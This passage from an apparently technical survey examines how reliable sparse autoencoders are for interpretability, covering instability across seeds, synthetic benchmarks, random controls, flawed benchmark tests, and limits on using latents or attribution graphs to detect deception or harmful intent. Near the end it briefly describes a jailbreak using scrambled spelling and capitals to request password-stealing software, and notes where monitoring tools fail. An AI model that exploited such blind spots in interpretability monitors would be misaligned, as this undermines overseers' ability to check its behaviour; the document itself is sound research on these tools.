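Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability across seeds is of this kind. The directions of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the subspace that best fitted the unstable latents in one run fitted those of other runs almost as well. This is good evidence that the instability isn't pure noise. But the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768, so agreement between runs on this subspace is weak evidence about any particular concept.

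Gerasimov and colleagues clarified the mechanism with a simulation. They built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. TopK SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but not the separate features within it. Instability within a shared subspace can therefore mean that SAEs are missing real features, rather than choosing between equally good descriptions.

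Unstable latents also seem to matter less to reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents did less damage to both the reconstruction and the network's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones. Because these results are averages over ordinary text, they are more reassuring for someone studying common grammatical patterns than for someone looking for a rare concept.

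### The same noun with an adjective

Many researchers read the set of active latents as a list of what the network represents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this reading in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by keeping the SAE fixed and making small changes to the input, such as from "shovel" to "yellow shovel". If the latents list properties, adding an adjective should switch on new latents and switch off few of the noun's. But typically between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off, and more did so with each further adjective.

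Absorption could explain some of this, since a latent for yellow tools might replace one for tools. But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents to a broadly similar extent. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, and most of these were close to zero on the noun instead of strongly negative. Many had probably fallen below the threshold for firing.

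This is weaker evidence against SAEs than disagreement between seeds, because the network's activation on "shovel" changes when "yellow" comes before it. The network may represent fewer of the noun's properties at that position, in which case a perfect instrument would also detect fewer. Still, an auditor shouldn't conclude that a property has disappeared from the network just because its latent stopped activating after a small rewording.

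### What the disagreement means

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide the activation space, not a universal list of the features a network uses. A harsher version of this view is that a latent that appears in one run and not in the next is a product of the starting weights, and that a readable description doesn't make it real. The harsher view seems right as a default for claims of the form "the network has a feature for X". Someone who makes such a claim from one latent in one SAE should at least check whether the latent recurs in other runs.

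A more generous view is that the network has far more features than any dictionary can hold, and each run finds some of them. The readable latents that only one run found fit this view. In the Pythia experiment, 42% of latents had a match in a second run. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would have no match in any of eight other runs. Paulo and Belrose found about 35%. SAEs would therefore have to find some features almost every time and almost never find a great many others more than once. The fitted curve implies that some latents would never have a match, though nine runs are too few to distinguish never from very rarely.

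Gerasimov and colleagues showed that pooling runs can be useful whichever view is right. They collected latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries from the ones that recurred most. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. Some latents drifted towards less repeatable directions during that training, so the usual objective seems to favour some instability.

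Dictionaries of different sizes can disagree without either being wrong, if the small one describes the activations coarsely and the large one describes them in detail. This explanation fits the base64 example well. It fits "blue square" less well, because a more detailed description should still include blue, and a large dictionary may have no latent for it. It also doesn't explain disagreement between seeds, since on this view two dictionaries of the same size should find the same features.

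Some conclusions may hold even if the latents change. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations, in which matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. A measure of how narrowly the networks' causal effects were concentrated nevertheless stayed stable across retrained networks. This doesn't directly show that the conclusion would stay the same if the SAE's seed changed. The direct test is to repeat an entire analysis with each new SAE and compare the conclusions, as Žliobaitė's definition of stability requires.

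### Why agreement would not be enough

SAE training runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope that every SAE in that release started from the same seed, so similarities between its SAEs may partly reflect their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues' comparison may have this problem too. In two of the three matched pairs they list, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which is extremely unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights.

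Training procedures can also create agreement between runs. When Liu restarted latents that had stopped firing, similarity jumped to 0.888 by the tenth pass through the data, then fell below the level of runs without restarts. Liu attributes the jump to the restarts and not to anything the SAEs had learned, though at its peak it would have looked like excellent repeatability.

The most serious problem is that all runs of the same design share its sparsity rule. ReLU SAEs with a size penalty are the most repeatable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, but the same penalty causes shrinkage and rewards absorption. If every run learned the same absorbing dictionary, the latents would match perfectly by every criterion above, yet every "starts with S" latent would fail to activate on the same words. Only a test on labelled examples would reveal these failures.

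## Tests with known answers and random controls

Researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose themselves, which is the closest SAEs come to calibration in physics. They also run controls that ought to fail, such as SAEs whose directions are mostly random. If such a control scores well on a test, a good score on that test is weak evidence that any SAE works.

### Planted features

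Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were present at a time. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target $L_0$ of 20, so its settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

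When all features were equally common, Batch TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. Batch TopK found only 3, while a plain TopK SAE found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active features in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. But Batch TopK differs from TopK only in sharing that limit across a batch, so finding the right dictionary seems to depend on small design details.

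In the next test, the features had unequal frequencies, from about three in a million to 6%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The TopK SAE therefore probably had latents for nearly everything in a typical activation and the others for only about half of it, a difference that explained variance didn't show.

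A wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations well because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space fairly densely. Even among random directions, the best one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with a given activation, which accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If 20 directions were picked one at a time and each removed the same share of what was left, about 9% would remain. Later picks remove a smaller share, but a careful search could still explain most of the variance with no correct directions.

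Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder for SAEs than data this simple. Realistic data might be easier in one important respect, because their data is unusually crowded. Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap with a typical cosine of about 0.1. With 20 features present, the overlaps add up, so the readout for an absent feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The readout for a present feature is about 1. Around 40 absent features would read above 1 by chance, twice the number present, so even an encoder that knew the true directions would fire more wrong latents than right ones.

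### Adding hierarchy and correlation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 present at a time. The test arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can occur only if its parent does, and at most one child of a parent can occur at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal". Some features also tend to occur together, and a few are much more common than the rest. The directions are much less crowded than in the 100-dimensional test, and by the same calculation, practically no absent feature has a readout as high as a typical present one.

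They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They then measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true feature directions and how accurately each latent fired for its best-matching feature.

Of the designs tested, Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though they explained relatively little variance. Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974. If precision and recall were equal, these scores would mean that a typical latent missed about 12% of the cases of its feature, and a typical probe about 3%. Linear probes can detect these features almost perfectly, so crowding doesn't explain the SAEs' errors here. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, as in the first-letter test.

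Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time instead of all at once, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more while their latents got worse. A more thorough search can find more ways to build an activation out of the wrong directions. The small fall in FVU that Engels and colleagues got from gradient pursuit may therefore be weak evidence that it chose better latents.

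Tests with known answers haven't settled how the designs rank. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark, TopK did best and Matryoshka did worst. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, but they didn't include plain TopK. The two teams also used different scores and training settings, which may explain why Matryoshka's rank differed.

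### Whether a synthetic calibration carries over

The main objection to synthetic tests is that a stand-in may differ from the real thing, as Collins argued about acoustic pulses. Synthetic activations are built as sums of a few fixed directions, but a real network might use curved features or some more unusual structure.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer that their benchmark is a lower bound on the difficulty. SAE designs assume sparse linear features, so a design that fails when the assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real network. This is a good reason to take failures more seriously than successes, but only if the synthetic data is easier than real activations in every way that matters. The 100-dimensional data may be harder because its features are so crowded. Nobody can check whether SynthSAEBench is easier, since researchers don't know how many features a language model has or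 how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but the figure of a billion is a guess. They acknowledge these unknowns and that there may be others nobody has thought to model.

SynthSAEBench reproduces several findings from language models: probes beat SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite worse reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs have worse latents despite better reconstruction. This is decent evidence that the benchmark captures some of what goes wrong in practice. But many different sets of features could produce the same findings with errors of different sizes, so we can't assume that a 12% miss rate on SynthSAEBench also holds for Gemma.

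Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the assumption that features are linear. Their results show that SAEs would perform poorly even if features were linear, but don't establish that features are linear. Both problems could affect a real SAE.

### Board games

Board games offer a compromise, because a network learns its own representation but researchers know much of what it should represent. Karvonen and others used transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts don't show the board, so the network has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves. At every move, researchers know, for example, whether there is a knight on f3.

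Karvonen and others scored the SAEs in two ways, which Shi and colleagues summarise. Coverage measures how well individual latents classify each property of the board. For each property, board reconstruction takes all the latents that were at least 95% precise on training games and predicts that the property is present in new games whenever any of them fires.

| Chess | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
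|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The same procedure recovered almost nothing from a network with random weights, so the SAEs clearly detected something the trained network had learned, though less than the probes did. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 is consistent with splitting and absorption, since only board reconstruction pools several latents. Someone looking for a property in an SAE should therefore combine every related latent before concluding that the property is absent, though even the combined latents fall short of a probe.

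Some of these scores could be misleading without further controls. At layer 1, where probes recovered little information about the board, the SAEs still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. The score fell to 0.01 when Karvonen and others excluded pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. Probes reached 0.89 for castling rights even in a network with random weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript.

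Tests with known answers also showed differences that didn't appear in the usual scores. SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered the board better than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes were indistinguishable on scores that don't use the known board. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on board games, although they led on SynthSAEBench.

These networks are narrow and deal with clearly defined properties, and the list of board properties is incomplete. A network may have features outside the list that a fair test should count, and it may represent some listed properties badly. Probes had an F1 below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts in chess, and the SAEs did worst on the same concepts. Without the probe results, readers could have mistaken the whole shortfall on those concepts for SAE error.

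### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network control to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found that automatic interpretability scores did not distinguish SAEs on trained transformers from SAEs on transformers with random weights.

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. Each token enters the network as its own vector, so an SAE could easily learn a latent that fires on "cat", and a language model could easily describe that latent. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned to do with it.

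In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the result but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained it. The chess experiments fit this reading, since board reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on a random network. SAEs on trained networks can differ greatly from SAEs on random ones even if an interpretability score doesn't detect the difference.

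### SAEs with frozen random weights

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with three kinds of restriction:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust when each latent fires.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide when latents fire are random. Training can still adjust the thresholds and directions.
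- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from observing an ordinary JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points.

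They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, a language model uses a latent's description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. In the probing test, a classifier detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most useful latent, and guessing again scores 0.5. In the editing test, they copy some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now says that Paris is in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French.

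The controls scored nearly as high as the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

The probing result is easy to understand, because some of the 73,728 latents will probably correlate with sentiment by chance. A high score for the best latent is weak evidence about the other 73,727.

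But these three pairs of numbers make the controls look stronger than they are, because no single control achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

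An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes (0) and how often the other facts stay the same (1). The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Shi and colleagues therefore treat layer 12 as the only informative comparison for editing.

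### How random the controls really are

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful control, and it is much less random than its name suggests. If a latent starts in a random direction $r$ and the network has a nearly perpendicular feature $f$, training can turn the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f.$$

This latent satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the latent's similarity is about 29 times the typical chance value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a random start is within reach of exact alignment with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. This bound holds for exact alignment, but partial alignment is always within reach and could be very useful.

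Their own results with stricter and looser limits support this. The table is for Batch TopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Letting directions turn just 18 degrees from their random start (a cosine of 0.95) raised explained variance from 43% to 69% and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Probing didn't improve, which suggests that it doesn't test directions.

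As a control, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that every latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. Probing and interpretability scores didn't change, because those scores depend only on when latents fire. The editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

There seems to be no direct published reply to the frozen-weight result, but Chanin's audit comes close. He also built an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, and set one threshold so that it had the same $L_0$ as the original. The original SAE beat it on all six tests, scoring 0.79 against 0.69 on interpretability and 0.86 against 0.74 on probing with five latents. So much of the frozen controls' success probably came from the parts that were still trained. But 0.74 is a high score for an SAE that has learned nothing, and someone who saw only that number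 might think it came from a mediocre trained SAE.

Aleksandar Makelov and others also found a task on which a frozen decoder does badly. GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the test is whether changing a few latents has the same effect as copying over an activation from a different sentence. Shi and colleagues report that a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs.

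Trained SAEs thus do better than random ones, at least on demanding enough tests. The frozen-weight result still shows that the usual scores for interpretability and single-latent probing are poor evidence that a latent's direction is right. Korznikov and colleagues reasonably recommend training all three controls alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each test. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* does the same for comparisons between seeds, reporting every similarity score next to the score of a random dictionary.

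### Auditing the tests

Chanin audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. These were two versions of probing, automatic interpretability, the editing test, and two tests that remove latents. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns to recognise a profession from data in which profession and gender always coincide. Researchers then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they remove the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and check whether other professions remain recognisable.

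Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least

$$t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor is larger than usual because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
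|---|---|---|
| Editing (disentanglement score) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A single run of TPP is nearly useless because the smallest difference it can reliably detect is almost as large as the score itself. Single-latent probing on five datasets couldn't reliably detect a gap of 0.03, the size of the one between the trained SAE and the best control in Korznikov et al.

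Chanin then tracked four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. When 500 latents were removed, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on. With the usual 10 removed, SCR still fell for both Batch TopK SAEs. A falling score is suspicious because it would mean that training makes an SAE worse, but it doesn't prove that a test is broken. Training rewards absorption and could in principle damage some latents while reconstruction improves.

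The stronger evidence comes from SynthSAEBench, where Chanin could check each score against the true features. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and added a perfect one, whose latents had exactly the right directions and values for the 4,096 most common features. On SCR with 10 latents removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 removed, SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). TPP scores at the usual setting were almost uncorrelated with how well the directions matched (−0.03).

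Chanin recommends that people stop using both tests, and the case for this is strong. It also weakens some earlier comparisons. For example, Karvonen found that brief end-to-end training made SAEs worse at removing a misleading cue, but this finding came from a test like SCR, so it shouldn't count for much.

Probing did better. Its scores mostly had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.9 with the quality of the directions for features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. For the other features, where a good test should show no relationship, the correlation ran from −0.41 to 0.23. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that shuffling the decoder left probing scores unchanged. The reason is probably that ordinary training teaches an SAE's encoder and decoder together, so when one is good the other usually is too. Probing scores can then correlate with the quality of the directions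 without measuring it, but they would miss a problem that affected only the decoder.

The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable test overall. The editing test and automatic interpretability both gave repeatable scores, and the editing test also reacted strongly to wrong directions. But Chanin couldn't check either against known features, because both need real language and the synthetic features have no meaning. The favourable result for probing depends on a synthetic benchmark that he helped create, and on its assumptions about linear features.

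Even the better tests do not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven differed clearly between variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, including SCR with 10 latents removed and single-latent probing on five datasets, the top-scoring variant was different for each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen the "best" one largely by luck.

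Probing also stops being informative well before an SAE is good. When the classifier could use 16 latents, almost every trained SAE in the synthetic test detected individual features with over 99% accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, or angles of roughly 38 to 56 degrees.

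## How the error reaches conclusions about circuits and safety

An auditor might use SAE latents to conclude that a network doesn't represent deception in some text, that a prompt is harmful, or that the network reached its answer through certain steps. The SAE's errors affect each of these conclusions differently, so one error figure for the whole SAE isn't enough to judge all three.

### Concluding that a concept is absent

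Suppose a network represents deception along a direction that holds 1% of the variance. An SAE with an FVU of 20% could miss that direction completely and lose the other 19% elsewhere, or it could reconstruct the direction perfectly and lose all 20% elsewhere.

To see when the FVU does protect a direction, let $w$ be a direction of length one that holds a share $s$ of the total variance $V$. The SAE's error along that direction is

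$$\text{FVU}_w = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(w \cdot e)^2}{s\,V}.$$

An SAE that ignores the direction, and always returns its average value, has $\text{FVU}_w = 1$. The part of the residual along $w$ can't be longer than the whole residual, so

$$\text{FVU}_w \le \frac{\text{FVU}}{s}.$$

In the deception example the limit is $0.20/0.01 = 20$, which rules out no amount of loss, since losing the direction entirely gives only 1. The limit is useful only when a direction's share of the variance exceeds the FVU. If deception held 40% of the variance, the SAE would have to reconstruct at least half of it. Apart from the first principal component, few directions are likely to hold that much.

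Even 1% is a large share for one concept. A concept that is present on one token in 1,000 would need a squared length of about $10V$ each time to reach 1%. With a squared length of $0.05V$, its share is 0.005%. An SAE with an FVU of 20% could miss 4,000 such concepts completely, and only an FVU below 0.005% would guarantee that the SAE had rebuilt any part of a given one. The lowest FVU that Delisle and Tan found among released SAEs was 5%.

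Measuring the FVU only on deceptive text doesn't solve the problem, because the concept still accounts for about 5% of the squared length on those tokens, well below 20%.

Someone with labelled examples can estimate $w$ with a probe and calculate $\text{FVU}_w$ directly. A low value would show that the reconstruction preserved the concept, though the concept's latent could still fail to activate because of absorption.

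### Detecting a property with latents

Two studies from 2025 tested whether latents make better detectors than ordinary probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They trained the ordinary probes, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, on the original activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

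They scored every classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

With so many classifiers to choose from, one based on SAE latents would sometimes win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the best method for each dataset on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then tested it on new examples. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the new examples.

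They expected latents to help more when data was poor, because a probe using only a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

Ordinary probes also did better on eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. In one of these, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. The latent may accurately represent an English-only feature. But its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms", and an auditor who relied on that description would miss every French mention.

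Descriptions can also be wrong on familiar text. Another latent identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the descriptions for "Italy" wouldn't have found it.

An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It used each latent's highest value over the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they applied the Anthropic method to 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information across tokens, which showed that much of the apparent advantage came from comparing SAE probes with weak ordinary ones.

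### Harmful intent and the lost information

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with jailbreaks that the training set did not contain. Some test prompts looked harmful but only asked the model to do something harmless, like repeat a text in capitals.

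A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of at least 0.999 on this second set. A single latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction. This separates information that the SAE lost from information it kept but spread over many latents. The table gives the drop in performance compared with a probe on the original activations.

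| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these drops are in AUC, the probe on the original activations misordered at most 1 in 1,000 pairs of unfamiliar prompts, and the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction misordered about 1 in 20. An auditor who tested the SAE only on familiar prompts would have found almost no loss.

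An SAE may have the right latents and still lose to a probe. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case 20 perfect latents might not be enough to detect it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. The comparison between probes on the reconstruction and on the original activations avoids this objection, because a perfect reconstruction would have caused no drop in performance, whatever the latents meant.

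The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share two authors and mostly used the same SAE release at the same layer of closely related models. Kantamneni and colleagues did, however, repeat their main results on Llama-3.1-8B. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. An ordinary probe is currently the better default for detecting a property that someone can label.

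### Error nodes in circuit diagrams

Probes can't explain how a network uses a concept. For that, researchers draw circuits, which are diagrams that show which parts of a network produce some behaviour and how those parts affect each other. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built circuits out of latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject.

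They measured how much each latent matters by swapping in its value from a contrasting sentence. Let $m$ be the model's preference for "are" over "is", and let $a$ be a latent's value. The latent's effect on "The teacher" is

$$m(\text{“The teacher”, with } a \text{ taken from “The teachers”}) - m(\text{“The teacher”}).$$

A large effect means the latent helps decide between singular and plural. Testing every latent this way would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from derivatives and kept the latents with the largest estimated effects.

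A diagram made only of latents would describe the network running on reconstructions. Marks and colleagues therefore added an error node carrying the residual wherever they used an SAE, so that the latents and the error node sum exactly to the original activation. The residuals accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

To test a circuit $C$, they replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated its faithfulness:

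$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But Marks and colleagues point out that counting an error node as equal to one neuron is unfair, because each error node carries an entire vector. When they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance collapsed. Removing those at the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using a different method of estimating effects.

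However, the residual doesn't seem to contain a second copy of the mechanism. Removing a few of the most important nodes left the model unable to do the task, even with all the error nodes in place. Most likely, the latents carry information the task needs, but later layers can't use it properly without the residual.

Faithfulness also falls when a circuit is small enough for a person to read. Marks and colleagues used a circuit of 86 nodes for their case study of sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. Their account of the mechanism was plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, meaning that it reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance.

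### Attribution graphs and their scores

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model produced one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds them with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder's latents predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so they can stand in for the layer's computation. In the paper's version, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

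Replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model this way left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half of the test prompts, all of which the original model got right but with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore added back the exact error at every layer and fixed the attention patterns at their original values for each prompt they studied. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

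The error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Two scores measure how often this happens. Both ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale their strengths so that those into each node sum to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. Marks and colleagues use "completeness" differently, to mean whether the model can still do the task without the circuit. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens.

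Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent, that latent gets 80% from an earlier latent, and the earlier latent gets 80% from a token, with the rest coming from error nodes each time. Completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ because the error compounds over the three steps.

| One example prompt | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
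| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

About 39% of the influence in the better graph therefore started at error nodes. The two methods had nearly equal completeness scores, so the difference in their replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, both close to the replacement scores in the table.

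People usually look at a pruned graph, which omits more than the full graph. In one example, a 236-node version had a completeness of 0.87 when pruned nodes counted as error. The default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70.

These scores measure how much influence goes through latents, but they can't show whether the latents describe the network's own steps. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data and still compute them differently from the network. In one example, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so its graph didn't show this reinforcement. If the network does reinforce these features over several layers, the cross-layer graph is less accurate, despite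 its shorter paths and better replacement score.

Error nodes can also hide the part of a graph that an auditor most wants to see. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike the transcoder's training data, as jailbreaks often are. A good average score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a graph will explain how a model responds to an attack.

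### What freezing the error assumes

Attribution graphs also treat the error as fixed. This is harmless when describing what happened on one prompt, because the error nodes hold the values they had on that prompt. But researchers also use the graphs to predict what would happen if they changed a latent. The error depends on the activation, so it would change too, and the graph leaves this out.

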